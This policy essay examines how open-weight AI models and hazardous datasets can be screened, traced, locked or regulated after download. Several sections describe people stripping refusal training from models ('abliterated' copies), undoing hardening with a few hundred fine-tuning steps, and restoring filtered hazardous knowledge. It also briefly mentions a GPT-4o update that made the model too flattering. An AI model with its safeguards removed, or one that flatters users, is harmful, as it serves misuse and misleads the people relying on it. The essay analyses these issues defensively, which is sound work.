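The best-known estimate of what money-laundering controls achieve comes from Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his figures, which show authorities intercepting about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, about $100 for every dollar intercepted. In 2011, the United Nations put the share intercepted at 0.2%, according to interest.co.nz,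 a New Zealand financial news site.

These numbers are very rough. Pol warns in the abstract of *Anti money laundering* (2020) that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings can't be definitive. Nobody can count criminal income directly. If it were $1 trillion instead of $3 trillion, the same seizures would amount to 0.3% of it. But even if Pol's share were too low by a factor of ten, 99% of the money would still get through.

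The amount of money intercepted is also an incomplete measure of success, since controls may deter some crimes, make laundering more expensive or give police a name to follow up later. The $300 billion estimate covers monitoring and reporting as well as identity checks, and doesn't give a separate cost for the checks. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) used several methods to assess the American system. They also found its effect hard to measure, but concluded that it is expensive and seems far from effective.

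### False alarms

Even a check much better than the ones in these tests would mostly flag honest people on a large hub, because almost everyone who uses a hub is honest. Suppose that 1,000,000 people request files, 100 of them are malicious, and a check flags 90% of the malicious people and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 malicious people and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flagged would be malicious.

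If the same check is used on 2,000 people requesting a hazardous dataset, 10 of them malicious, it catches 9 and wrongly flags about 20. Almost a third of the flagged people are then malicious.

| | Whole hub | Hazardous dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Requesters | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious requesters | 100 | 10 |
| Malicious, flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Malicious, missed | 10 | 1 |
| Honest, flagged | 9,999 | About 20 |
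| Chance that a flagged person is malicious | 0.9% | 31% |
| Time to review all flagged people, at one working day each | About 40 years | About six weeks |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. The results differ because about 1 in 10,000 requesters on the hub is malicious, compared with 1 in 200 for the dataset. To do as well on the hub as it does for the dataset, the check would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 5,000 honest requesters.

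The hub also has to pay for the first check. The Commerce Department's cloud proposal allowed 20 minutes for an identity check. At that rate, one employee would need about 167 years to check a million people, or four months to check 2,000.

A hub could put everyone it flags through a second check. If that check were as accurate as the first, it would leave 81 malicious people and about 100 honest ones still flagged, a manageable number, but it would also clear 9 malicious people the first check had caught. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. An independent scientist who fails the first because she has no university email address will probably fail a second that asks for a university reference.

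All these inputs are invented, and nobody knows how many of a hub's visitors are malicious. The share of malicious requesters assumed for the dataset could be too high. If its requesters were no more dangerous than the hub's visitors, there would usually be no malicious person among the 2,000, and all 20 or so alarms would normally be false. Screening could still be worthwhile, because reviewing 20 people takes little work and the harm from a malicious person getting one dangerous pathogen dataset could be enormous. Small, hazardous collections can therefore be worth screening even without a precise estimate of how many requesters are malicious. An entire hub has neither advantage, because most of its files are harmless and the reviewers would spend nearly all their time on honest people.

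Screening is the wrong tool for a different reason when most users have a harmful purpose. About 60% of the submissions to AI Forensics' image-editing applications tried to undress or sexualise someone. Such a platform would do better to block the function or remove the application than to look for the minority of acceptable customers.

### What weakens a check

The 90% detection rate is probably too high, because malicious people adapt to the check, most easily by supplying false evidence. A scanned passport is easier to fake than a certified copy, which is why *Global Shell Games* counted firms that accepted plain scans as only partly compliant. The researcher in China who invented an American affiliation to get NIH data didn't need a forged passport.

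Borrowed or stolen accounts are harder to detect. More thorough document checks don't help, since the documents are real and belong to the person named on them.

Honest buyers can also turn malicious after a purchase. A student may download a hacking dataset for a thesis, then lose a job two years later and use the data for extortion. If 0.5% of the honest requesters in the example later turned malicious, that would be 10 people, as many as were malicious at the start. Even a perfect check at the time of download would have approved them all.

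Sellers may have little incentive to screen customers well, because they lose a sale each time they refuse a customer and careful firms compete with careless ones. According to NTI, the introduction to the November DNA policy includes this complaint on behalf of responsible suppliers.

### What strengthens it

An institution can vouch for an applicant because it knows them better than any marketplace could. Vouching works best when the institution also has something to lose. Under the DNA policy, a violation by one researcher can count against the whole university, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. That gives a university a reason to ask what its staff are ordering. Vouching still fails when the applicant misleads the institution too.

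Audits with undercover buyers, the method the researchers used, show whether a check works in practice. They also give sellers a reason to screen every order carefully, if sellers can't tell which are tests. NIST's planned test orders would audit DNA screening this way. In *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit, announced similar tests for 2024 and 2025 that would use invented customers with different backgrounds.

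However, publishing the results could help malicious buyers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set 2030 targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and customers and for 90% to catch dangerous orders in realistic tests. They also want enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't tell which suppliers would let an order through. An auditor of model hubs could meet both aims by publishing overall failure rates and giving the hubs' names only to the regulator.

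The evidence on penalties is mixed. In *Global Shell Games*, firms that received emails mentioning the international rule and the punishment for breaking it followed the rule no more often than firms that received emails without this warning. But the warning came from a customer, who had no power to punish them. Some countries that license these firms have near-perfect records, which suggests that supervision matters more than knowing the law. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found that countries with stricter rules in 2010 tended to have more compliant firms, although the rules explained only about 17% of the variation. The United States was the largest exception, with firms complying far less than its laws would predict.

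Refusals achieve little if the applicant can try elsewhere. Suppose ten hubs hold the same hazardous dataset and each catches a malicious applicant 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, an applicant who tries all ten has a 65% chance of getting the file from at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the hubs share a list of refusals and honour it, the applicant succeeds only if the first hub misses them, so the chance falls to 10%.

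If one hub wrongly flagged an honest person, a shared list would cut that person off from all ten, so the list would need an appeal process and a record of the reasons for each refusal. It would also stop only people who keep using the same name. Resellers replaced each banned Claude account with another, so the list's effectiveness would depend on the identity checks behind it.

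## Can a downloaded file be recalled, traced or locked?

Sharing lists of refused applicants doesn't help hubs protect a file once an approved user has posted it publicly. This happened in 2023 to LLaMA, a language model that Meta released only to selected researchers. People have since built archives meant to keep models available whatever the hubs decide, and researchers have looked for ways to trace copies or limit what the copies can do.

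### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and approved researchers' access case by case, according to CyberScoop. *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (Vincent, 2023) reports that the model leaked on the message board 4chan a week later. Copies then spread over BitTorrent, where people download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server to shut down.

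Meta's LLaMA was the first proprietary AI model from a major technology company to leak to the public, according to Vice, as cited by Fortune (2023). Meta said it would continue its open research. In a June letter published by the U.S. Senate (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Mark Zuckerberg how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to track the copies. They considered the leak predictable and complained that LLaMA would write a message from someone posing as a son who needed money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

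A leak is likely when a file has many recipients, even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people and each has a 0.1% chance of passing the file on. The chance that all of them keep it private is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. With 100 recipients it would be about 9.5%, and with 5,000 it would be more than 99%.

For the risk across 1,000 recipients to fall to 10%, each recipient could have only about a 1 in 9,500 chance of leaking the file. No identity check can measure trustworthiness that precisely. The calculation assumes that recipients act independently and leaves out theft, which would add to the risk.

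### Ungated copies on the same hub

People who want a gated model often don't need BitTorrent, because Hugging Face hosts ungated copies. Meta gates Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model, but Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning tools, offers an ungated copy. According to Unsloth's *Llama 3.2 1B Instruct*, people and programs downloaded that copy 390,823 times in one month. Nous Research's *Meta Llama 3 8B*, a copy of another Llama model, had 251,431 monthly downloads, and Unsloth's *Llama 3.2 1B* had 120,955.

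Some users download ungated copies of a model instead of requesting access to the original. In the forum thread *Hugging Face Gated Community*, one user advised another, whom Meta had refused, to try Unsloth's ungated models. The adviser had always used them because getting permission was too much trouble. In *Access request*, Jasonzggdsz asked Meta to reset a rejected request for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which Unsloth was offering to everyone.

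Most downloads still seem to go through Meta's gate. Featherless, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, listed 4,092,493 apparent monthly downloads for the gated original and 226,922 for Unsloth's copy, which would give Meta about 95% of the combined total. But the gate matters most for the people Meta refuses, and they can easily download Unsloth's copy instead.

Hugging Face could find many of these copies without new technology. Unsloth's page names Meta's model as its base, so Hugging Face could automatically apply the original's gate to any upload that declares such a link. Uploaders might then leave out the link. Hugging Face would also be imposing a restriction that Meta hasn't asked for, since Meta's licence lets users redistribute the model.

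### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset has had mixed results. In 2019 the makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two large datasets for training recognition software, took them down after criticism of how they had gathered and used people's images. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's set of celebrity photographs, and DukeMTMC was a set of surveillance videos from Duke University.

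*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, a third face dataset, or datasets and models made from them. In a 20% sample, papers published in 2020 had used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Scaling up the sample suggests about 270 and 365 uses in the year after the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they couldn't find every derivative. Their count also leaves out most use outside published research.

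MS-Celeb-1M stayed in circulation through copies on Academic Torrents and the Internet Archive, and through five derived datasets that still contained its images. The original DukeMTMC had apparently disappeared, but two derived datasets still contained images from it. Twenty GitHub projects also offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, so a developer could benefit from the photographs without having them.

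The makers didn't give researchers a clear reason to stop, either. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over", which made the removal sound routine. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research ethics rules, but not through official channels. A researcher who found a working copy might reasonably have thought it was still acceptable to use.

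Use may have declined later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier research. The two searches used different methods, so some of the drop may come from the change in method. A slow decline is still plausible because academics care about their reputations and journals can refuse papers. These pressures don't affect a company or police force that uses the data privately.

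### Archives built to survive takedowns

The copies of MS-Celeb-1M survived without much planning, but some newer sites try to make copies last. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises links to models "that can never be taken down". The site makes torrents of permissively licensed models from Hugging Face, of which it counts more than 669,000. Visitors don't need an account, and they can compare each file's SHA-256 fingerprint with the one on Hugging Face, so they don't have to trust whoever sent it.

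Pirate Face's promise depends on seeders, the people who keep a complete copy online for others. The site listed between 1 and 9 seeders for each trending model, although an illustration there shows a model with 1,240. The 765 GB DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had one. If Hugging Face deleted that model and its only seeder went offline, nobody could download it from Pirate Face. The site also depends on Hugging Face for new models, because people can submit only those already hosted there.

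LibreAGI, a members-only archive, tries to solve the seeder problem by giving members credit for seeding, at four times the usual rate when theirs is the only copy, according to *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for users of the PyTorch programming library. On 30 November 2026, the archive's public catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of them abliterated models, which are edited to suppress refusals. All 33 matched the files on Hugging Face, where the original pages were still online and ungated. The members were therefore storing copies in case Hugging Face removed the models.

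LibreAGI also screens its customers. People join by invitation or by submitting an application for review, which makes it harder to get into than most of Hugging Face.

Torrents can become unavailable when people stop sharing, or "seeding", the files. llama.garden, another list of model torrents, has a form for reporting files that nobody is seeding. GitHub told NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, that most things posted online remain obscure unless platforms help people find them. Deleting a model from Hugging Face removes it from the place where most people search, even if it survives elsewhere. NTIA adds that people who use very large models often need commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests have more effect.

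A takedown is useful against casual users, but it doesn't recall copies already downloaded. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o too flattering, it restored the previous version for its users. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model.

### Marking each recipient's copy

A developer could instead prepare for a leak by marking each recipient's copy differently. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes two types of mark. One is a set of small changes spread across the weights. The other is an unusual behaviour trained into the model, such as a particular reply to a secret prompt. The developer would record which recipient got which mark, then check for the marks in any copy that turned up on BitTorrent.

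The best of these marks are hard to remove, according to Casper and colleagues, but none survives everything. A mark can be lost when someone trains a new model on the marked model's answers, or makes several kinds of change in succession. In tests of a related kind of mark, which appears in the text a model writes, ordinary quantization or fine-tuning could make the mark undetectable. Groups such as lmstudio-community routinely quantize models, so a mark might vanish without anyone trying to remove it.

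Damage to a mark also makes false accusations more likely. Suppose each copy carries 40 yes-or-no signals set at random. An innocent recipient's mark would match the leaked copy with a chance of 1 in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If changes to the leaked copy made 30 of the signals unreadable, the other ten would match by chance 1 time in 1,024. Among 1,000 recipients, about one innocent person on average would then match as well as the leaker.

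Even an undamaged mark identifies only the account that received the file. Someone may have stolen the recipient's copy, or the recipient may have signed up under a false name. If the file came through a Hugging Face gate with automatic approval, investigators would usually get a username and an email address. Marks therefore work best after a thorough identity check, and they are useless for an open model that anyone can download anonymously.

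Marking each recipient's copy would also create more work for the hub, which could no longer send everyone the same file. Storing 1,000 marked copies of GLM-5.2, a 1.51-terabyte Chinese model, would take about 1.5 petabytes unless the hub added each mark during the download.

The marks would help mainly by deterring recipients who knew about them. If fear of discovery halved each recipient's chance of passing on the file, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients would fall from 63% to 39%. That reduction is worth the modest cost, but the developer would still have to plan for the model becoming public.

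### Testing whether one model descends from another

Fingerprint checks find only exact copies of a file, while descent tests are designed to detect similarities that remain after further training. Training normally starts from random numbers, so separately trained models should be no more similar than chance would predict. A fine-tuned model keeps much of the original's structure. The test measures how similar two models are and estimates how likely that similarity would be if they were unrelated.

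Casper and colleagues report that researchers have reconstructed model family trees from weights alone and can compare two models with few resources. One recent method works by querying a model, without access to its weights, and might help a developer show that a commercial chatbot runs on a model whose licence forbids such use.

Checking a whole hub is much harder. Comparing every pair of Hugging Face's 3 million models would take about 4.5 trillion tests. But a hub concerned with 50 hazardous models could compare each new upload with those 50. At 5,000 uploads a day, that would mean 250,000 tests, which seems feasible if each test takes little compute. A false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 would still produce about 25 false alarms a day, so staff would have to review the matches before removing anything.

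Tests of a model's origin have trouble with merged models. Many developers combine the weights of several models, but current methods mostly assume a single parent. Distillation is also a problem, because the new model learns from the old one's answers without inheriting its weights. Uploaders may also disguise a model's origin, and researchers haven't developed reliable tests for that.

Descent tests could help enforce a rule that listed hazardous models and their derivatives, as the American rules list some fentanyl ingredients and their chemical relatives. With these tests, a hub could apply the rule to a renamed copy even if the uploader had removed every reference to the original. The tests can't yet measure how much each parent contributed to a merged model, so regulators would still have to decide how closely related a model must be for the rule to cover it. The tests also can't find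 copies that nobody uploads or offers to the public.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of models from which someone has stripped that training. Hardening is training meant to make such changes more difficult. In one version, during training, the developer simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the model so that those attempts work less well. Another, called unlearning, is meant to erase hazardous knowledge the model has acquired.

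Researchers measure these defences by how much fine-tuning it takes to undo them. One step is an adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, even the strongest last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and many fail within dozens. Examples and steps are different units, but these results suggest that the inventors' own tests are too easy. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

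Having to run several hundred training steps is a small obstacle for an attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack needing thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also has to collect suitable training examples, which might take longer, but it isn't clear how much of a barrier that is.

The delay applies mainly to the first person who succeeds, who can then upload the altered model for everyone else to download. Hardening therefore has to defeat the most skilled person who tries. A hub can preserve some of the benefit by removing altered copies quickly, since casual users must then find another copy or repeat the work.

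Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded model families released in 2025 and found no mention of hardening. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what someone could do by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes. The other developers may have done more than they published. Without such tests, a government deciding whether a model is safe to release knows only how the developer's version behaves, and users may soon fine-tune it to behave very differently.

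### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Filtering the training data looks more promising. If a model has never learned how a dangerous virus spreads, an attacker has to teach it, which is harder than switching off its refusals. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and the models trained on filtered data resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In one experiment, the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

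Kyle O'Brien, who led that experiment, is also the second author of the review that praises it. Other teams have also reported successes, but researchers who tested a version of filtering on gpt-oss found it ineffective. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes the difference hard to explain.

Results so far suggest that filtering works best when it removes an entire technical field. It is less effective against narrow scientific topics and general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse. It may work poorly for hacking, because the same knowledge helps people attack and defend programs. Removing a whole field can also make a model less useful to honest people. The filter in O'Brien's experiment removed many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones.

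Someone can also restore knowledge that developers filtered out of a model's training data. Researchers recovered some of what Evo 2's developers had left out by fine-tuning it on 110 human viruses. This can be even easier with a language model, which may not need any further training. O'Brien's filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Both approaches need a source of hazardous information, so filtering works better alongside restrictions on dangerous datasets, though those restrictions don't help when the information is available in libraries.

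Another drawback is that a developer may discover that a filter failed only after a long and expensive training run, and fixing it could mean starting again. A hub would also have to take the developer's word that it used the filter. Cryptographers are working on proofs of training, which would let a developer demonstrate what went into a model without revealing all the data, but producing one for a model with billions of parameters currently takes far too much computing power.

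### Locking weights to approved hardware

Hardware locking controls who can run a model even after the file has spread. In a typical design, the developer encrypts the weights, and the user's chip receives the decryption key only after proving that it is an approved type. It proves this with a secret key built in at the factory. The weights stay inside a protected part of the chip, where the user can run them but can't copy them. An approved researcher could still have posted LLaMA on 4chan under this system, but the file would have been useless on other people's computers.

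The protection lasts only while the hardware is secure. If one person extracts the decrypted weights, everyone else can use that copy. Casper and colleagues also point out that smaller developers may not be able to afford the specialised equipment the system needs, and that it would be difficult to maintain as open models and the software around them change. They expect it to be useful only in niche applications.

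With split deployment, users run some of the model's layers on their own machines and the developer runs the rest on its servers. The machines have to communicate for every word of an answer, which makes the model slow. If the developer keeps only a small part, attackers can reconstruct it fairly easily, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model would have to stay hidden to prevent this.

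The other method uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Users could hold the whole encrypted model but would need the developer to encrypt each request, so the developer could refuse a request or cut off a user. Existing tools are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. Llama 3.2 1B, which can run on a phone, is more than ten times too large, and GLM-5.2 is thousands of times too large.

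A model under any of these restrictions isn't open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run it independently. Casper and colleagues see locking as a possible stage before a fully open release, when the developer can still watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. If a model is too dangerous to release openly, the developer could keep the restrictions permanently. It would then have to decide which users to approve, as a provider of hosted access does.

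### Deterring, delaying and preventing

| Measure | What it can do | When it must start | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a page | Delays people who look in the usual places | At any time | A copy elsewhere |
| Individual marks | Deter recipients who gave their real names | Before each copy leaves | A false name, a theft or a damaged mark |
| Descent tests | Deter re-uploading to hubs that use them | At any time | Disguise, merging or distillation |
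| Hardening | Delays the removal of safeguards | During training | More fine-tuning, then sharing the result |
| Leaving data out | Prevents some abilities, until someone supplies the knowledge | Before training | The missing data, or a document that contains the answer |
| Hardware locking | Prevents use on unapproved machines | Before release | One extracted copy |

The two measures that can prevent misuse, filtering and locking, must both be chosen before the model is public, and neither gives complete protection. Filtering is more practical because developers already do it and it leaves the model open to everyone. Its best results so far are in biology, where a rare failure could do the most damage. Locking covers any kind of misuse but gives up most of what people value in open models.

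Deterrence depends on the recipient having something to lose. A marked file might make a university virologist more careful, but it wouldn't worry someone who had used a stolen identity. Delay helps more against hacking than against deepfakes, because software companies can use the time to fix flaws, while a person in a photograph has nothing comparable to fix.

Deletion and descent tests are the only controls left for models that are already public. Hugging Face could remove the originals of all 23 abliterated models in LibreAGI's catalogue and use descent tests to catch attempts to upload them again, but LibreAGI's members could still trade the models as long as at least one person kept seeding each file.

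## Which laws and intermediaries still have force after the download?

LibreAGI's members can keep a deleted model in circulation, but they still live under some country's laws. Companies that use, host or make money from a model also have customers and bank accounts to lose. Governments and businesses can therefore put pressure on people after a download, even though they can't recall the file. The effect depends on whom each measure binds and whether anyone enforces it.

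### Licences

A developer can use a model's licence to forbid lawful uses. According to *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Cooley, licences for open-weight models may restrict commercial use or the volume of use, and some forbid using the model's answers to train a competing model. Meta's terms for its Llama models also prohibit military use.

In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military reportedly used Llama despite Meta's ban on military use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this alleged use as evidence that developers have limited means of enforcing such terms. Meta could have closed the researchers' accounts, but they already had the file. To win damages, Meta would probably have had to persuade a Chinese court to rule against the country's armed forces.

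Copyright protection for weights is also doubtful. American copyright protects the work of human authors, whereas training software sets the weights automatically. A developer could argue that its staff chose the data and the architecture, but a court might not accept those choices as authorship of the weights.

Whether copyright covers model weights matters most when someone passes them on. Suppose a student accepts a model's terms and then posts the weights on BitTorrent, where a stranger downloads them. If copyright covers the weights, the stranger has probably infringed it, and the developer can demand that any host delete its copy. If it doesn't, the developer can sue the student for breach of contract but has no obvious claim against the stranger, who never agreed to the terms.

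Hosts can enforce a licence without going to court. Gorwa and Veale discuss Hugging Face's removal of the singing Xi Jinping models in this context.

Licences have more force inside companies. Cooley advises businesses to read a model's terms before using it and to trace the licensing history of any version modified by someone else. A company that skips these checks may later have to explain itself to an investor or a large customer. It may also break a term by accident, because the permissive label on a derivative may not cancel the original developer's conditions.

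### The EU ban on "nudification" tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added both bans to the Act.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the ban's conditions. A provider, meaning the person or company that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such images. The provider of a general image editor can also break it if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result, users can get them without significant technical changes, and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse,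 and filtering prompts and outputs.

Some image-editing applications on Hugging Face seem to meet the second description, since AI Forensics got most of those it tested to undress a person with one short prompt. Whether the ban covers a downloadable adapter is less clear. The ban applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model doesn't become a system until someone adds other components, such as a user interface. An uploader who posts only weights might therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief published before the ban took effect, urged the EU to make the ban cover the misuse of open-weight models. The European Commission could settle the question in its guidelines, and is taking comments on a draft until 8 January 2027.

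Providers must also correct misuse that people report, but the regulation takes account of how they released the system, including whether the release was open-source. A company that runs an image editor on its own website can add a filter the same day, while a developer who has published the weights can only release a safer version and hope that people switch to it.

The ban on use is narrower. A "deployer", the AI Act's term for someone who uses a system under their own authority, breaks it only by using the system in order to make the forbidden material. Accidental output doesn't count, and neither does lawful work with a tool that lacks safeguards. The definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional activity, so the ban probably doesn't cover a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate at home, and prosecutors would have to rely on national criminal law.

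The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €1 million up to €70,000.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the EU's ban on AI nudification, and victims can complain to them or go to court. On the ban's first afternoon, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), which cites research for Green members of the European Parliament. The tenth, which seemed to have gone, was governed by Estonian law. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU.

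One afternoon is too short to test a law that depends on investigations. But it makes sense that a site under an EU country's law would close first, since its owners are the easiest to fine. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm comes from small sites, many of them offshore.

Offshore sites still depend on large companies that EU regulators can reach. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudification tools since 10 September 2025. Six of the ten leading sites let visitors log in with a Google account, and five used services from Cloudflare, which helps keep websites fast and online. If these companies refused to serve them, the sites would lose many of their customers, even if no regulator found the owners.

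The Commission seems to have had this in mind. On the first day of the EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but not Hugging Face, how they were preventing the spread of such apps (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, 2026).

### A British offence of possession

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it illegal to possess an AI model for generating child sexual abuse images, or to adapt, supply or offer to supply one, according to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The offence applies across the United Kingdom and carries up to five years in prison.

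The start date is less certain. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) reported that the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April and would take effect on 29 June, but in late August the official online text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked some provisions as not yet in force. Even if the offence started in June, it is too early to tell how often prosecutors will use it.

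A possession offence applies however someone got the file. Having a banned generator on a laptop is the same crime whether the person downloaded it from a marketplace, got it through a torrent or copied it from a friend's memory stick. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person sold it, and deleting the original page is no defence.

Banning possession suits models made to generate child abuse images because they have no legitimate users. A ban would be much harder to apply to a model that finds software flaws, because security staff need the same file as attackers. The government would have to license legitimate users, and would then have the same difficulties judging applicants that NIH and the chemical regulators already have.

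Police also have to find the file. The Act lets border officers require people to unlock their devices, but only if the officers reasonably suspect them of carrying digital child abuse material. Refusing is an offence. This power applies only at the border.

Britain has separate offences for tools that create fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), police guidance issued on 15 October, concerns people who make or supply the tools, and its title doesn't mention possession.

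### What European hosts must remove

The EU's Digital Services Act governs companies that store or publish other people's material. A host is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it must act promptly once it knows. It must also give people a way to report such material. EU countries can't require a host to monitor everything its users upload.

The nudification ban should make reports about AI tools more effective. Previously, a complaint that an application on Hugging Face could undress people in images mainly concerned the company's own content policy. If the application now breaks EU law, the same complaint may give Hugging Face notice that it is hosting something illegal, and the company risks liability if it does nothing.

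Shultz and colleagues criticise the system because it acts only after the harm and depends on victims to find and report the material. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, who appeared in deepfake pornography or were associated with it in some way. Manipulated sexual images of eight women were still online. For 22 members, they found pages with a link to a nudification app next to the member's biography or portrait. A member on such a page may have no fake image to report yet, although the page links to a tool for making one.

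The strictest duties under the Digital Services Act apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face reported 18 million users worldwide, so it probably falls below the threshold, although the law also counts visitors without accounts. X exceeds the threshold, and European regulators opened investigations into it under both the Act and data protection law after a scandal over sexualised AI images, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

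The EU also sets no fixed deadline for removal, while new American and British rules give platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. Those rules concern images, but delay does more damage with a model, because everyone who downloads it before removal can keep making new images.

Shultz and colleagues want regulators to search for violations themselves. They also propose requiring app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. A company that failed to prevent abuse could be liable, as under some British laws.

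### The American argument over Chinese models

In the United States, the main dispute in 2026 was over whether to restrict open-weight models because of who made them. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The Trump administration held off on listing them because it feared a confrontation with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters.

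The dispute sharpened in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and, on 27 July, published its weights. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model so far, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026).

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which summarises Axios reporting, describes several responses that US officials had already considered. The National Security Agency could have warned businesses about Chinese models, or the Commerce Department could have used its supply-chain powers. A draft executive order would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability if someone compromised them. Colleagues worried about the effect on innovation stopped these plans. By July several of those colleagues had left, and the remaining officials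 preferred to discourage Chinese models gradually through government purchasing rules, warnings and the threat of the Entity List.

The Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, so listing DeepSeek would not by itself make it illegal to download a model that DeepSeek published. The listing might still deter American businesses from using its models if they want to avoid trouble with the government.

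Proposed federal purchasing rules would reach further into the software industry. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or buying software built on them, such as an American company's office assistant. A section of the Senate's defence bill would ban the models of ten named developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, from the Defense Department, along with models substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, quantization, merging or distillation.

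That definition is broad enough to cover a renamed copy, but officials would have trouble proving some cases because tests of whether one model descends from another work poorly on merged and distilled models. The Defense Department would often have to rely on what the seller told it, though a contractor that lied would risk losing its contracts.

Neither proposal was law in mid-October, and Commerce had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over the alleged copying of American models. American companies had strengthened their own defences. Anthropic reported that new measures against distillation had cut the reasoning text that copiers could extract from its models by 90 to 99%. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, suggested that such defences made government action less urgent.

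When the government acted in November, it restricted remote access to American chips. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Later that month, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described two pressures on Chinese developers: the chip rule and American companies' efforts to stop them from copying models. Neither the rule nor those efforts prevent an American from downloading Kimi K3.

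### Could a ban on hosting work?

Some critics want Washington to go further and act against dangerous open-weight models from any country. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the administration's voluntary safety review excludes open-weight models. He wants the government to review them and ban those that fail. Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, which are subject to American law, would have to enforce the ban.

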